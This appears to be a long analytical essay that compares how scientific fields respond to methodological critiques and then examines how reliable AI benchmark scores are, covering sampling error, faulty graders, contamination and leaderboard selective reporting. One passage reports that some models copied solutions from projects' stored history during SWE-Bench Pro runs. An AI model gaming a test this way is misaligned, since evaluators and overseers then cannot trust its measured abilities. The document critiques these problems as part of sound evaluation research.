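In these cases, critics had usually published their objections years before officials acted. Officials were moved to act by failures they could not easily explain away, such as a banking crisis or a DNA test that cleared a prisoner. Such failures expose faulty tools haphazardly, because many crimes leave no DNA to test and a bank can sell insurance against rare disasters for years before one happens.

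## What decides how a field responds?

The developers of FSL, a brain-imaging program, tightened a faulty default setting ten months after critics published a large test of it. Psychologists took about fifty years to act on warnings about small samples. The critics were right both times, so being right doesn't explain the difference in speed. Philosophers and sociologists of science have several theories of how researchers respond to such problems. Most of these theories are older than the disputes over genes, brain scans and regressions, so nobody could have fitted them to those cases.

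### Four answers to a counterexample

Imre Lakatos, the philosopher whose "monsters" MacKenzie compared with infinite variance, worked out his ideas on a dispute in geometry. In 1758 Leonhard Euler proposed that in any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the numbers of corners *V*, edges *E* and faces *F* satisfy

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 is 2.

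The sociologist David Bloor (1978), in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, summarizes the proof that opens Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*. The proof treats the solid as hollow and made of rubber. After one face is cut out and the rest is stretched flat, the total should be 1. Drawing lines between corners until every face is a triangle leaves the total unchanged, because each line adds one edge and one face. The triangles can then be removed one by one in a way that also leaves it unchanged. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

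In 1812 Simon Lhuilier, who had been looking at crystals, found an exception. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so its total is 4.

A mathematician who wants to save the formula can deny that this nested cube is a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. He wrote his book as a classroom debate, in which one pupil calls the nested cube "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample" (quoted in Aberdein, 2019, *Mathematical Monsters*). The pupil then needs a new definition of a polyhedron that excludes the nested cube, and another when the next monster appears.

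Exception-barring means accepting the counterexample and narrowing the claim, so that the formula covers only solids without hollows. Mathematicians later added terms for the exceptions. For a solid with closed hollows but no other complications, for example, the total is 2 for the outer surface plus 2 for each hollow, or 4 for the nested cube.

In monster-adjustment, the mathematician keeps the formula and counts differently. The small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid, has 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 12 corners, for a total of −6. But if the five points of each star are counted as separate triangular faces, the same solid has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, and the total is 2.

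Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. When we cut a face out of the nested cube's outer surface, the inner surface is still closed and separate, so the whole can't be stretched flat. The theorem therefore holds only for solids that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The same condition rules out a solid shaped like a picture frame, whose total is 0. An exception-barrer would have needed one exception for hollows and another for holes, and would not have known why either was necessary.

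All four moves appear in the disputes over statistical tools. The dentists' defenders came close to monster-barring when they blamed wrongful convictions on individual analysts. SPM's developers used exception-barring when they replied that the theory behind cluster inference holds only at high thresholds. Clark and Engle adjusted a monster by treating a wild price change as an ordinary draw from a temporarily wider normal curve, and Stevens adjusted another by widening the definition of measurement. Economists came closest to Lakatos's own method when they found the comparison that made their regression fail and built estimators without it. In the terms used for whole fields, exception-barring and monster-adjustment usually domesticate a critique, while revising the proof absorbs it. But Lakatos's list doesn't predict which move a field will choose.

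### Bloor's social explanation

Bloor tried to supply that prediction using two scales from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. "Group" is the strength of the boundary between members and outsiders, and "grid" is the strength of the ranks and roles inside. A village whose members work, marry and spend their leisure among themselves is high on group, and an army is high on grid. Bloor hypothesized that each combination of group and grid goes with a particular way of handling counterexamples.

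| | Weak outer boundary | Strong outer boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong internal ranks** | theorem and counterexample coexist, with no attempt to reconcile them | monster-adjustment and exception-barring |
| **Weak internal ranks** | revising the proof | monster-barring |

In a small, closed group without settled ranks, a rival can use a counterexample to take over, so the leaders try to reject the counterexample and expel the rival. In a large system of secure institutions, nobody can expel anyone, and people get ahead by reconciling the theorem with its exceptions. Where individuals compete freely, they are rewarded for producing something new, so a counterexample is an opportunity.

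Bloor's main evidence came from German universities. In the eighteenth century they were mostly closed corporations that chose their own professors. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, ministry officials took over appointments there and judged candidates by their publications and their reputation among specialists elsewhere. By the 1840s Prussian academics were competing to make discoveries. Lakatos had dated the first deliberate use of his preferred method to 1847, when Philipp Seidel repaired a theorem by Augustin Cauchy about sums of continuous functions. Mathematicians had known of exceptions to the theorem since the 1820s but had left them alone. The dates fit Bloor's argument well, but Seidel worked in Munich, in Bavaria, and Bloor admitted that his evidence covered only Prussia.

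The philosopher John Worrall replied in The British Journal for the History of Science (1979). According to Aberdein, Worrall pointed to Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand, whom Henri Poincaré had described as very different mathematicians even though they came from the same school at the same time and under the same influences. Worrall also found it "grossly implausible" that Poincaré's response to polyhedra simply reflected his social circumstances. Aberdein answers that Hermite and Bertrand's surroundings did differ, since Hermite followed German mathematics closely and Bertrand didn't. He adds that Douglas later allowed for individuals who react against their culture. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a mathematician who doesn't fit can count as a rebel.

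Bloor had already raised some of these problems. Lakatos's pupils use all of the moves in the same classroom. People may also argue in the style of the institution they want rather than the one they are in. Ernest de Jonquières used two different moves, barring solids with hollows and tunnels as monsters but adjusting star-shaped ones. Bloor therefore preferred to apply his theory to a field's shared knowledge rather than to individuals. He had also estimated where particular mathematicians stood on the two scales from the arguments they used, so those placements can't confirm the theory without separate evidence about where they worked.

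### Rivals, gatekeepers and generations

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that scientists give up a framework only when they have a rival to replace it, not merely because it conflicts with the evidence. Every framework has some unsolved problems, and researchers without a framework would have no way to choose their next experiment. Kuhn was writing about whole theories such as Newton's mechanics, but a researcher who has to analyse data next week is in much the same position with a statistical tool.

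In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), the sociologist Richard Whitley compared fields by how much researchers depend on one another for recognition and resources, and by how uncertain they are about which problems matter and what a result means. When dependence is high and uncertainty is low, a few leaders can set standards for everyone. In the opposite case, researchers can ignore a standard they dislike and publish elsewhere. These two factors suggest how quickly and evenly a change will spread once the leaders want it, but not whether they will want it.

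The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They counted the papers published in each scientist's specialities before and after the death, and compared the change with that in similar specialities whose leading figure had lived.

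Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison specialities, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which fully offset the fall after five years. The number of papers by these other scientists that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited half did not clearly change. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the speciality before.

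The analysis is related to the two-way regression that economists had to repair. It could have the same flaw because the effects grew over time, but the flaw would tend to make the rise look smaller than it was.

These scientists apparently did not block newcomers directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the funding panels of the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders may instead have been unwilling to challenge a famous figure, since the rise was about 13% for stars with above-average citation counts and about 4% for the others.

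This supports part of Planck's claim, since the death of a leader does open a speciality to new people and ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the new papers overturned what the star had believed, and they cite three earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They also warn against applying their result to fields organized differently from the life sciences.

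### The cases compared

The next table scores thirteen of the disputes. A substitute counts as usable if an ordinary practitioner could have used it while the critics were making their case. A demonstration is easy if critics could show the tool failing on data where the right answer was known, or in a way that outsiders could understand. Control is concentrated if a few editors, developers or officials could have changed what most practitioners did.

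| Critique | Usable substitute | Cost to past results | Public demonstration | Control of journals and software | Outside users | Critic right? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite variance of prices | no | high | hard | concentrated | traders, banks | partly | domesticated |
| Significance testing in psychology, 1960–2010 | partly | high | hard | scattered | few | mostly | domesticated |
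| Small samples and flexible analysis, from 2011 | yes | high | easy | scattered | few | yes | absorbed in new work |
| Psychological scores as measurements | partly | high | hard | scattered | schools, clinics | partly | mostly domesticated |
| Peeking at unfinished experiments | yes | medium | easy | scattered | companies | yes | absorbed in some software, much less in practice |
| Candidate genes for depression | yes | high | easy | mixed | few | yes | absorbed |
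| Cluster inference in brain imaging | yes | medium | easy | concentrated | few | mostly | absorbed in new work |
| Two-way fixed effects | yes | medium | easy | concentrated | policymakers | mostly | absorbed |
| Economists' policy models (Lucas) | no | high | mixed | mixed | central banks | mostly | absorbed over decades |
| Value at risk | yes | low | hard until 2008 | mixed | bank regulators | yes | absorbed in the rules, less in practice |
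| Fingerprint matches | partly | high | easy | scattered | courts | mostly | domesticated |
| Bite marks | no | high | easy | scattered | courts | yes | rejected by many courts |
| Microscopic hair comparison | yes | high | easy | concentrated | courts | yes | absorbed, with old cases reviewed |

Whether a critique came with a usable substitute best predicts whether the field changed. Seven critiques came with one, and six of those led to substantial change. Of the six critiques without a full substitute, only Lucas's led to substantial change, and that took decades because economists had to build the new models first. They probably persisted because Lucas had asked for models based on rational choice, which theorists already wanted to build. Mandelbrot, by contrast, had asked economists to give up variance.

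Public demonstrations help explain when fields acted. Mathematicians had offered alternatives to value at risk by 1999, but the Basel Committee proposed one only after the 2008 crisis. Psychologists had Cohen's handbook on sample sizes from 1969 and mostly ignored it until simulations and failed replications showed that small, flexible studies could produce false findings. These before-and-after comparisons within a field are more convincing than comparisons between fields, because the same people, or at least the same institutions, had the alternative available throughout. But other things changed too, and by 2011 it was far easier to share data and organize a hundred replications online.

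Critics achieve less when they show that a method is invalid but there is nothing to replace it. Analysts' disagreement over photographs of bite marks was as clear as any problem shown in brain imaging, but forensic dentists had no better way to read injured skin, and many courts kept accepting bite-mark evidence.

Peeking shows that an error can persist even when it is easy to demonstrate and correct. Anyone can simulate the damage in a few minutes, and corrected methods have been available for years, yet experimenters still often stop at the first significant result. They gain from the error, and in many companies nobody rejects the results. Journal editors have shown that such pressure can work. Medicine's leading editors jointly insisted on confidence intervals and changed how researchers reported results, while psychology's reforming editors acted mostly alone and failed to change reporting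 in their field.

Concentrated control over a field's tools can help or hinder their correction. It let a handful of developers repair brain-imaging software for thousands of users, but in finance a few powerful journals and departments helped keep the normal curve in use.

The number of past results a field would have to give up matters less than one might expect. Psychiatric geneticists gave up almost everything they had published on the 18 favourite genes for depression. It may have helped that the genome-wide method had its own large research groups, whose reputations didn't depend on the old findings. The outsiders in Azoulay's study were in a similar position. The econophysicists were also outsiders, but they published mainly in physics journals, where economists could ignore them.

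### Which theories fit?

Kuhn's claim fits the research fields best, provided we read it as he meant it, which is that a rival is necessary for change but doesn't guarantee it. The long neglect of Cohen's handbook shows that a rival isn't always enough. Few journals followed the one that banned p-values without settling on a replacement. Geneticists stayed with genome-wide studies through years in which these found nothing clear for depression, so a rival doesn't have to succeed at once if researchers believe it will work with more data. Courts are an exception. A judge can exclude bite-mark evidence without replacing it, because the trial can continue with other evidence.

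Bloor's hypothesis fits finance fairly well. Financial economists had clear ranks and a strong boundary against outsiders, and they responded with adjustments and added terms, as he would have predicted. But economists with much the same hierarchy later revised their regression in the way he expected from open competition. The two episodes were fifty years apart, so the profession could have changed in between. Psychology is a harder case for him because psychologists responded in two different ways during the same period. Since 2011 they have tightened their rules on samples and selective analysis, while most of them still add up questionnaire answers as before. The same departments and journals produced both responses, so the structure of the field can't explain the difference.

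Whitley's account explains why some fields respond faster than others. Brain-imaging researchers depend on three main software packages, whereas psychologists can send a rejected paper to dozens of other journals. Like Bloor's theory, Whitley's account does not easily explain why a field would respond differently to two critiques at the same time.

Generational replacement, which Planck thought drove scientific change, was neither necessary nor sufficient in these cases. FSL's developers and the economists changed their tools within a few years, too quickly for one generation to replace another. In psychology, someone who finished a doctorate when Bakan published his criticism in 1966 would have been about 70 in 2011. A whole generation had retired by then, but its students had learned the same test from the same kind of textbook.

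### Do fields simply accept what is correct?

A defender of these fields could argue that the table overcomplicates the matter, and that fields simply accept critiques that are right and reject those that are wrong. On this view, researchers dropped the candidate genes because the findings were false, and kept assuming a finite variance because the variance is probably finite. This explanation fits the long-run record quite well. Psychologists were also right not to adopt the physicists' demand that sensations be physically added, and none of the thirteen fields fully accepted a critique that later evidence refuted.

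The delays are much harder to explain on this view. The critics were right on the main point about brain scans, value at risk, small samples and bite marks. The criticism of brain scans led to a repair within a year, but the Basel Committee took 17 years to replace value at risk in its rules, psychologists took about fifty to address small samples, and American courts were still dealing with bite-mark convictions in 2025. If researchers and officials responded only to whether a critic was right, the delays should depend on how long the evidence took to gather. But Cohen's survey had already shown the lack of statistical power in 1962, and nobody needed new data to see that value at risk ignores the size of the worst losses.

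Fields also adopt mistaken remedies, such as the textbook advice to test a method's assumptions before choosing the main test.

In finance, the argument depends on which of Mandelbrot's claims we mean. Salazar concludes that economists were biased towards desirable mathematical properties and against established facts, but the established fact was the heavy tails, and economists accepted those. Bouchaud defends a more modest version of Mandelbrot's position, in which extreme moves are an ordinary part of markets rather than deviations from a well-behaved equilibrium. Finance has accepted the data but only part of this position, since its standard models still start with a normal curve and add the extremes afterwards.

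*Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program* (Collin, 2022) discusses Bloor's complaint that philosophers of science are dualists, who explain good decisions by reasons and bad ones by social causes. The cases partly support him. Economists kept assuming a finite variance because it was convenient, before they had good evidence for it, and this led them towards the truth. Psychologists kept using small samples for the same reason, but that led them away from it. The explanation also has to include evidence, though. The software developers responded to Eklund's test because false positives kept appearing in scans with nothing to find, and no change in the developers' social position would have produced that result.

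### How far can thirteen cases be trusted?

Six factors with only two values each can combine in 64 ways, so thirteen cases leave most combinations unseen. The cases also aren't independent, because three come from American courts and at least three from psychology, where the same journals and textbooks appear each time.

The cases in the table are also famous, which distorts the sample. Historians have little to write about when a field quietly corrects a mistake, and there may be no record of a critic whom a field ignored completely. These gaps probably make open conflict and long delays look more common than they are. Critics who turned out to be right are also more likely to become famous, so the table can't show how fields usually treat bad criticism.

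The scores depend on hindsight. In 2005 no single laboratory could recruit enough patients for a genome-wide study, so someone scoring the case then might have written "no" for a substitute that looks obvious today. Cohen's tables were so easy to use that psychology before 2011 could have been scored "yes" instead of "partly". With those two changes, having a substitute would distinguish the outcomes much less well, and more of the explanation would rest on public demonstration. Judgments about whether a critic was right also depend on hindsight, because they come mostly from later researchers in the same field.

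A fairer test would be to take every methodological critique published in a few journals in, say, 2000, have people score each one on the factors using only what was known that year, and then look up how each field responded.

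## How accurate are AI benchmark scores?

A benchmark score can be wrong even if everyone agrees on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The benchmark may have too few questions, the grader may reject correct answers, or the AI system may have been trained on the questions. Critics raise all of these problems, and they also argue that benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named for.

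### From tasks to a score

Most benchmarks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, consist of a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator puts each task into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The evaluator also decides whether the model can use tools, such as web search, and how many attempts it gets. A grader marks each answer, and the score is the average mark. The grader may be another language model, a program that compares the answer with a reference solution, or a set of tests that run the model's code.

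Each of these choices affects the score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. It was right in 79% of its attempts, but it got 91% of the questions right at least once. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's share of correct attempts with another model's share of questions answered correctly at least once would be misleading.

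The set-up of a test can affect a score even more than the counting. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 research-level problems from a benchmark called CritPt. Ansari and colleagues got 83% on 56 of those problems, before changing any of their wording. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66%, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in evaluation. They didn't have the official solutions, so they derived their own.

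### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its creators could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the uncertainty. If each answer is either right or wrong, a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right has a standard error of

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

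For a model that scores 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.6 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. Halving the margin would take 792 questions. Mandelbrot's objection about infinite variance doesn't apply here, because scores between 0 and 1 always have finite variance.

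Repeating each question reduces a score's margin of error, but only up to a point. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 198 questions, the margin is 7.0 points with one attempt per question, 4.9 with four, and 4.0 with unlimited attempts. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Treating these questions as independent is the same mistake as counting thirty teeth from three patients as thirty patients. A clustered standard error corrects for this. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the average and adds these products to the variance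 calculation. If the answers within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than they appear from the separate scores. Suppose two models answer the same 198 questions, and one gets 160 right and the other 150, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is 8.1 points, so it could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 20 questions, with the first right on 15 and the second on 5, a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question, has a margin of 4.4 points. The first model's lead is then statistically significant.

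Leaderboards also face the problem of multiple comparisons, as candidate-gene studies did, because ranking just six models means comparing 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both a paired analysis and a correction for multiple comparisons.

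These methods are all decades old, but researchers have largely published scores without any margin of error, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for applying the methods. The margins that are published can be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a stated margin of 5.6 points should be between about 9 and 14.

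Sampling error is mainly a reason to distrust small differences between scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain that rise. But OpenAI found other reasons to distrust the scores.

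### Faulty questions and graders

In each SWE-Bench Pro task, a model tries to make a change that programmers once made to a real software project, and the benchmark then runs tests on the model's code. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which the company stopped using in February 2026. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated each of these, a researcher made the final decision and found 200 broken (27% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34%).

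Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so correct code failed. Others checked so little that incomplete code could pass. These faults can therefore lower or raise a score. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

Physicists who reviewed six physics benchmarks for Ansari and colleagues found that some questions had no single answer. One question about an energy didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two results differ by a factor of four. Graders also rejected correct answers. One gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference solution was the equivalent √6*P*/18. The team then corrected or removed the faulty questions and tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a single grading method.

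| Benchmark | Questions found to be faulty | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Order of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 of 202 | 47% | 79% | same |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 of 50 | 61% | 87% | same |
| CritPt | 21 of 56 | 32% | 88% | same |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 of 100 | 13% | 95% | same |
| PHYBench | 13 of 100 | 27% | 90% | changed |
| UGPhysics | 18 of 100 | 83% | 92% | changed |

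Some of these increases are less impressive than they look. On every benchmark except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removed the faulty ones. Removing 86 failures from the 202 questions in HLE-Physics would by itself raise a score of 47% to about 82%. This selection could also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. The 26-point rise on CMT-Benchmark is stronger evidence, because the physicists reviewed every question, kept 49 of the 50 and used the same grader before and after.

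*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which an AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. Experts who checked 56 of these findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be lower, but the agent also missed some faults that a benchmark's own maintainers had found.

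One reply to these audits is that faults may not change which model comes first. If 30% of the questions are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of the sound questions scores 63%, and one that can solve 80% scores 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the order stays the same. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar pattern in benchmarks that ask questions about images. On one benchmark, between 28% and 48% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable. But correcting for such mistakes changed the order of the four models on only two benchmarks, and each time only two adjacent models swapped places.

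But this reply depends on the faults affecting every model about equally. One grader accepted "$5" and rejected "$5.00", which penalizes a model for how it formats answers. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers corrected a benchmark. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which removing badly written questions changed rankings more than removing questions at random. The badly written questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the writing caused the change.

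Faulty questions also matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions are impossible. A model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 questions in total, and the impossible ones make up 18% of those failures. For a model that solves 95% of the other 90, they make up 69%. Faults that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore cause most of the remaining errors a few years later.

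Finding faults in benchmarks has become cheap, but fixing them is harder. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to audit 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15. When Balepur and colleagues had language models rewrite flawed questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, 56% to 68% of the revised questions had new flaws.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train language models on huge collections of internet text and many benchmarks are freely available online. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

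Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can test the model on fresh questions written after that data was collected. A lower score on these is a warning sign of contamination, though the fresh questions may simply be harder. A comparison like the economists' difference-in-differences can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 60% on the fresh ones, while a model trained before either set existed scores 50% and 45%. The fresh questions seem to be about 5 points harder, so contamination might explain the other 15 points of the first model's drop. This is a rough estimate, because harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

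Another method is to rewrite the old questions, for example by changing the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. A model that knows how to solve the problem should do about as well as before, while one that memorized the answer will often fail. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang that altered the tasks in SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, and found that scores on the original tasks overstated what models could do. Evaluators also have to check that their changes take effect. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an error that kept all the formatting changes to two multiple-choice benchmarks from reaching the scoring program's prompt, so a model's score would have stayed the same however much it depended on the original format.

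Evidence of contamination is strongest for coding. In 2024, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5% between coding problems that closely resembled text in the training data and problems that didn't. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have published coding scores despite finding signs of contamination themselves. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI reported evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some problems in three coding benchmarks.

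Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. New questions don't prevent this if the model can open files that contain the solution.

Developers differ widely in how much they train their models on material similar to benchmark questions. This training isn't cheating, but it can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one that has had less of it. The usual defence of benchmark scores is that contamination inflates them for every model, since all models train on much the same internet. This may be true of exact copies of the questions, but it is less true of training on similar material.

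### Selective reporting

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, users write their own prompts instead of using fixed questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes with a formula much like the Rasch model, except that an AI model's chance of winning depends on its opponent's strength instead of a question's difficulty.

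*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

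Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a developer who can see both ratings will publish the higher one. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This is the same error as running 27 experiments and reporting only the most successful. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of the gain from choosing the best one would be real. Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test privately, but they want a public limit on the number of versions tested and every score published.

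"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena's contests. In an experiment, replacing 70% of a model's training examples with data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so their interpretation should be checked, but the experiment with identical copies of a model is easy to repeat.

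LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that a developer who submits fewer models than a rival isn't being treated unfairly. This partly answers the complaint about fairness, although Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratories among the private testers. The reply doesn't answer the statistical complaint, because the highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average even if every developer can test several models privately. Discarding the private votes and collecting new ones after release would solve that problem.

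Developers can also choose which benchmarks to publish. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or give any other company's results, so nobody outside OpenAI could check the number.

### Can rankings hold when scores don't?

The main defence of benchmarks is that, although a score is a poor measure of how good a model is, scores can still show which of two models is better.

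The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition systems. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed. They thought the new images were slightly harder and found no sign that years of competition on the old test had caused the drop. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, then built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, which ranked in exactly the same order as before.

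Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why this works in his 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In an essay of the same title, published by the institute, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that their main scientific product is rankings, not scores. But he doesn't think this defence carries over easily to language models. Every system in the ImageNet experiments learned from the same data, whereas today's developers choose their own, so a ranking partly reflects who prepared best for the test. Quanta Magazine's October interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

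Rankings of language models do agree less. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order 24% of the pairs differently.

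Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this and found that two mathematics benchmarks then ranked models much more consistently. This suggests that unequal practice caused much of the disagreement. The remedy requires training each model further, which outsiders often can't do with a commercial system.

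Combining many benchmarks makes a ranking more stable overall, but not necessarily at the top. In *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), two combined rankings of 603 model configurations had a tau of 0.86, so they disagreed about only 7% of pairs. But the model Kimi K3 was ninth in one and seventeenth in the other. Leading models are easy to rank above old ones, but much harder to rank against each other when their scores are nearly equal. The choice of tasks can also change which model comes first, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found with different selections from the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark.

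When a leaderboard combines rankings from several tasks, adding other models can reverse the order of two models whose own scores haven't changed. For example, a leaderboard might rank models by their average place on three tasks. If model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Suppose two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead.

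Rankings are often good enough for a developer deciding which of two versions to improve, but they are of little use when a law or a safety policy depends on an absolute score. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and impossible to pass, a model that completes 65% of the sound ones scores only 45.5%, so the policy doesn't require the safeguards, even if the model ranks above all the others. Contamination would raise the score instead, so the company can't correct for these errors by adding a fixed amount.

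OpenAI says that measurements of its models' abilities inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a ranking to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a threshold to a certificate, which has to justify trust. A company that doubts a benchmark can try a model on a small scale first, but regulators often can't. When a rule requires a certain score, developers also have a reason to optimize for it. Safety and alignment benchmarks, the ones most relevant to such rules, had the highest share of major faults in Wang's audit.

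## Do AI benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for?

A benchmark can have sound questions, a fair grader and no contamination, and still have a misleading name. If a model scores 90% on a test called "language understanding", we know that it answered 90% of those questions correctly, but we need more evidence to conclude that it understands language.

Raji, Bender and colleagues made this charge in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, and finds that the door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that no benchmark can measure general vision or general language understanding, just as no museum can contain everything, and that adding more tasks wouldn't help.

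One of their main examples was GLUE, the language benchmark that preceded SuperGLUE. Its creators collected 30 suggested tasks from colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The remaining tasks were all in English and didn't systematically cover negation or what speakers imply without saying it. ImageNet had similar gaps, with about 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

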